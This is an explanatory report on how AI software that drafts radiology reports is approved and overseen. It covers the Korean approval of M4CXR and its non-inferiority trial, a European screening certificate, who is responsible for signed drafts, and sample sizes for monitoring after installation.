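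Mall and colleagues state that neither model is cleared or approved for clinical use in any jurisdiction and that nobody should use them to guide patient care. Harrison.ai released a successor, Harrison.Rad 2, in November 2026, also for research only.

### South Korea and Europe

In January 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline for approving medical devices based on generative AI, the first in the world according to Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025).

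The ministry has since approved M4CXR, software from the Korean company Deepnoid that drafts chest X-ray reports, as a Class 3 device. Deepnoid announced the approval on 26 June 2026 (Kim, 2026, *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*), but Bizhankook's *Beyond Interpretation to Judgment* dates the approval to April. M4CXR reports on a fixed list of 41 types of finding, which makes an error rate easier to define. By the end of August, Deepnoid had supplied the software to Pusan National University Hospital and signed a contract with Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital, as part of a government programme (Money Today, 2026, *DeepNoid supplies chest X-ray AI 'M4CXR' to Hwasun Chonnam National University Hospital*).

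The evidence for the approval was a retrospective trial at several hospitals. It compared the rate of wrong interpretations in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports and found the drafts "non-inferior", overall and in outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and people having screening. If $p_{\text{AI}}$ and $p_{\text{rad}}$ are the two error rates, a non-inferiority trial succeeds when the upper end of the confidence interval satisfies

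$$\text{upper limit of } (p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{rad}}) < \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is a margin that the researchers choose beforehand. Kim gives neither the margin nor the error rates, and the result depends heavily on the margin. In the Mayo Clinic study, MAIRA-X made 1.6 percentage points more critical errors than radiologists, with an interval from 0.36 to 2.85. With a margin of 3 points MAIRA-X would have counted as non-inferior, even though it reliably made more errors. With a margin of 2 points it would have failed.

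The Korean trial also compared drafts with finished reports on stored X-rays, so it could not measure what happens when a radiologist edits a draft, which is how hospitals will use M4CXR.

In Europe, companies need a CE certificate. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes one that Vara obtained in September 2026 for breast screening. In 32 countries, Vara's software may report exams it judges normal without a radiologist's review. This gives software more independence than the Korean approval does, but for a much simpler output. A normal screening report has one conclusion, so a developer can measure how many cancers occur among women whose exams the software judged normal. A European certificate for free-text chest X-ray or brain CT reports is hard to find.

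### Who answers for a signed draft

Aidoc and Harrison.ai both say that a radiologist reviews and approves every report. In practice, this makes the radiologist answerable for errors carried over from the draft. Blankemeier told Palmer that the radiologist's job would change from dictating reports to checking and editing them, which he called a very challenging problem because some reports are long.

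This division of responsibility protects patients only if the radiologist checks the image. Harrison.ai's 49% figure doesn't show how much of the saving came from less dictation and how much from less searching of the image. Hong asked whether radiologists might be "diluting our expertise" by accepting mediocre drafts.

Radiology societies have published little on AI drafting of reports. The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology seems to be the exception, with its 2025 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*. Twenty thoracic radiologists tried a drafting program, KARA-CXR, on 60 cases and then took part in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The society considers such software promising for improving efficiency and easing staff shortages, but considers its accuracy, reliability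 and clinical utility uncertain. Testing one program on 60 cases can inform expert opinion, but the sample is too small to estimate how often serious errors occur.

### Monitoring after installation

The societies' position on monitoring is broader and applies to all imaging AI. In January 2024, five of them, including the American College of Radiology and the European Society of Radiology, published joint guidance that hospitals should keep checking an AI tool's performance after installing it. In August 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that the Korean ministry was drawing up criteria for certifying how makers control their AI devices and manage the devices' safety.

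Monitoring that regulators require often runs late. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, describes a study of FDA-authorised breakthrough devices in which 19 of the 46 follow-up studies the agency had required were delayed. The devices had been on the market for an average of 2.4 years, and companies had recalled 9 of 75. Most of these devices are unrelated to radiology, so the figures only suggest what a drafting program might face.

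A hospital could monitor drafts with little effort by recording how much radiologists change them. A sudden rise in edits, for example after a software update, would reveal some faults. But a radiologist who overlooks an error doesn't edit it, so this method misses the errors that reach the patient. Alternatively, a second radiologist could reread a random sample of signed reports without seeing the drafts.

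The sample would have to be large. Suppose 3% of reports normally contain a critical error, and a hospital rereads 100 reports a month and investigates when it finds seven or more with one. It would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubled to 6%, it would detect the change in any given month only about 39% of the time. Rereading 400 reports a month and investigating at 19 would give a similar false alarm rate and detect the doubling about 88% of the time, but the extra reading would use up some of the time the drafts saved.
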